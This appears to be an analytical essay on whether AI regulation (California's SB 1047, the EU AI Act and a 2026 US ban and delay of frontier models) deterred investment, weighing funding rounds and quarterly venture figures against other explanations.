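Investors had months to react to California's SB 1047 before the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Safe Superintelligence, which has an office in Palo Alto, announced its first $1 billion on 4 September, while the governor was still considering the bill. Given its funding and ambitions, the lab could well have crossed the bill's thresholds, but Andreessen Horowitz invested in it despite having campaigned against the bill.

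The investors may have settled the terms earlier, or guessed that Newsom would veto the bill. This is also only one deal, and a lab with a less famous founder might have had to wait. Still, the bill did not stop investors from backing the kind of company it would have regulated most.

Regional investment figures appear to reflect badly on the EU's AI Act. Private AI investment grew by 7 per cent in Europe in 2025, compared with 160 per cent in the United States and 32 per cent in China, according to Stanford HAI. Europe had 639 newly funded AI companies, and the United States had 1,953.

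But Europe was far behind long before the Act. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. Stanford HAI's European total also includes Britain, which is outside the EU and attracted more than a quarter of the money. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they could have affected only the last five months of that year's figures. Much of the American increase came from very large funding rounds for companies that have no European equivalent.

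Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, has trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It raised its €1.7 billion in the month after the duties began, which was more than half of the $3.2 billion that European generative AI companies raised that year. American venture firms joined the round, but ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led it. This fits the pattern that Jin and colleagues found after the GDPR, though ASML had its own commercial reasons to invest.

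The most direct government interference with frontier models came in June 2026, with the Fable 5 ban and the GPT-5.6 delay. Paul Kedrosky said during those weeks that investors were "hugely bearish". The Prometheus round is not evidence of how they reacted, because it became public the day before the ban.

American venture investment fell afterwards, from about $145 billion in the second quarter to $98.4 billion in the third. A single Anthropic round in the second quarter accounts for the whole drop. Without it, the second-quarter total would be about $80 billion, less than the third-quarter total, although the latter still includes that quarter's largest round. There were an estimated 5,012 deals in the third quarter, slightly above the average for the first two quarters. AI companies received about 69 per cent of the money invested in the third quarter, a smaller share than in the first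 half of the year but a larger one than in 2025.

Other sources also show no collapse. KPMG (2026) describes worldwide investment in the third quarter as lower than in an exceptional first half but well above historical norms. American companies had raised $60 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase reported by Reuters (Chauhan, 2025). Crunchbase and PitchBook count differently, but the difference in method is probably too small to explain a $38 billion gap.

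It is less clear what happened to new labs. AlleyWatch's *The September 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) reports that American start-ups raised $27.9 billion in September, 54 per cent more than in August. Four companies raised $9.9 billion of that, and without them September's total would have been no higher than August's. They were Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI; Cognition, which sells an AI programmer; the tunnelling firm The Boring Company; and the rocket maker Stoke Space. None of the four is the kind of lab that the government might treat as it treated Anthropic.

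Kedrosky was also talking about the price investors would pay for a lab, and a lab can raise a great deal of money at a lower price than it hoped. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to sell shares to the public. Their share prices should be a better guide to how seriously investors take the risk of another ban, because both have already lost sales to government intervention.
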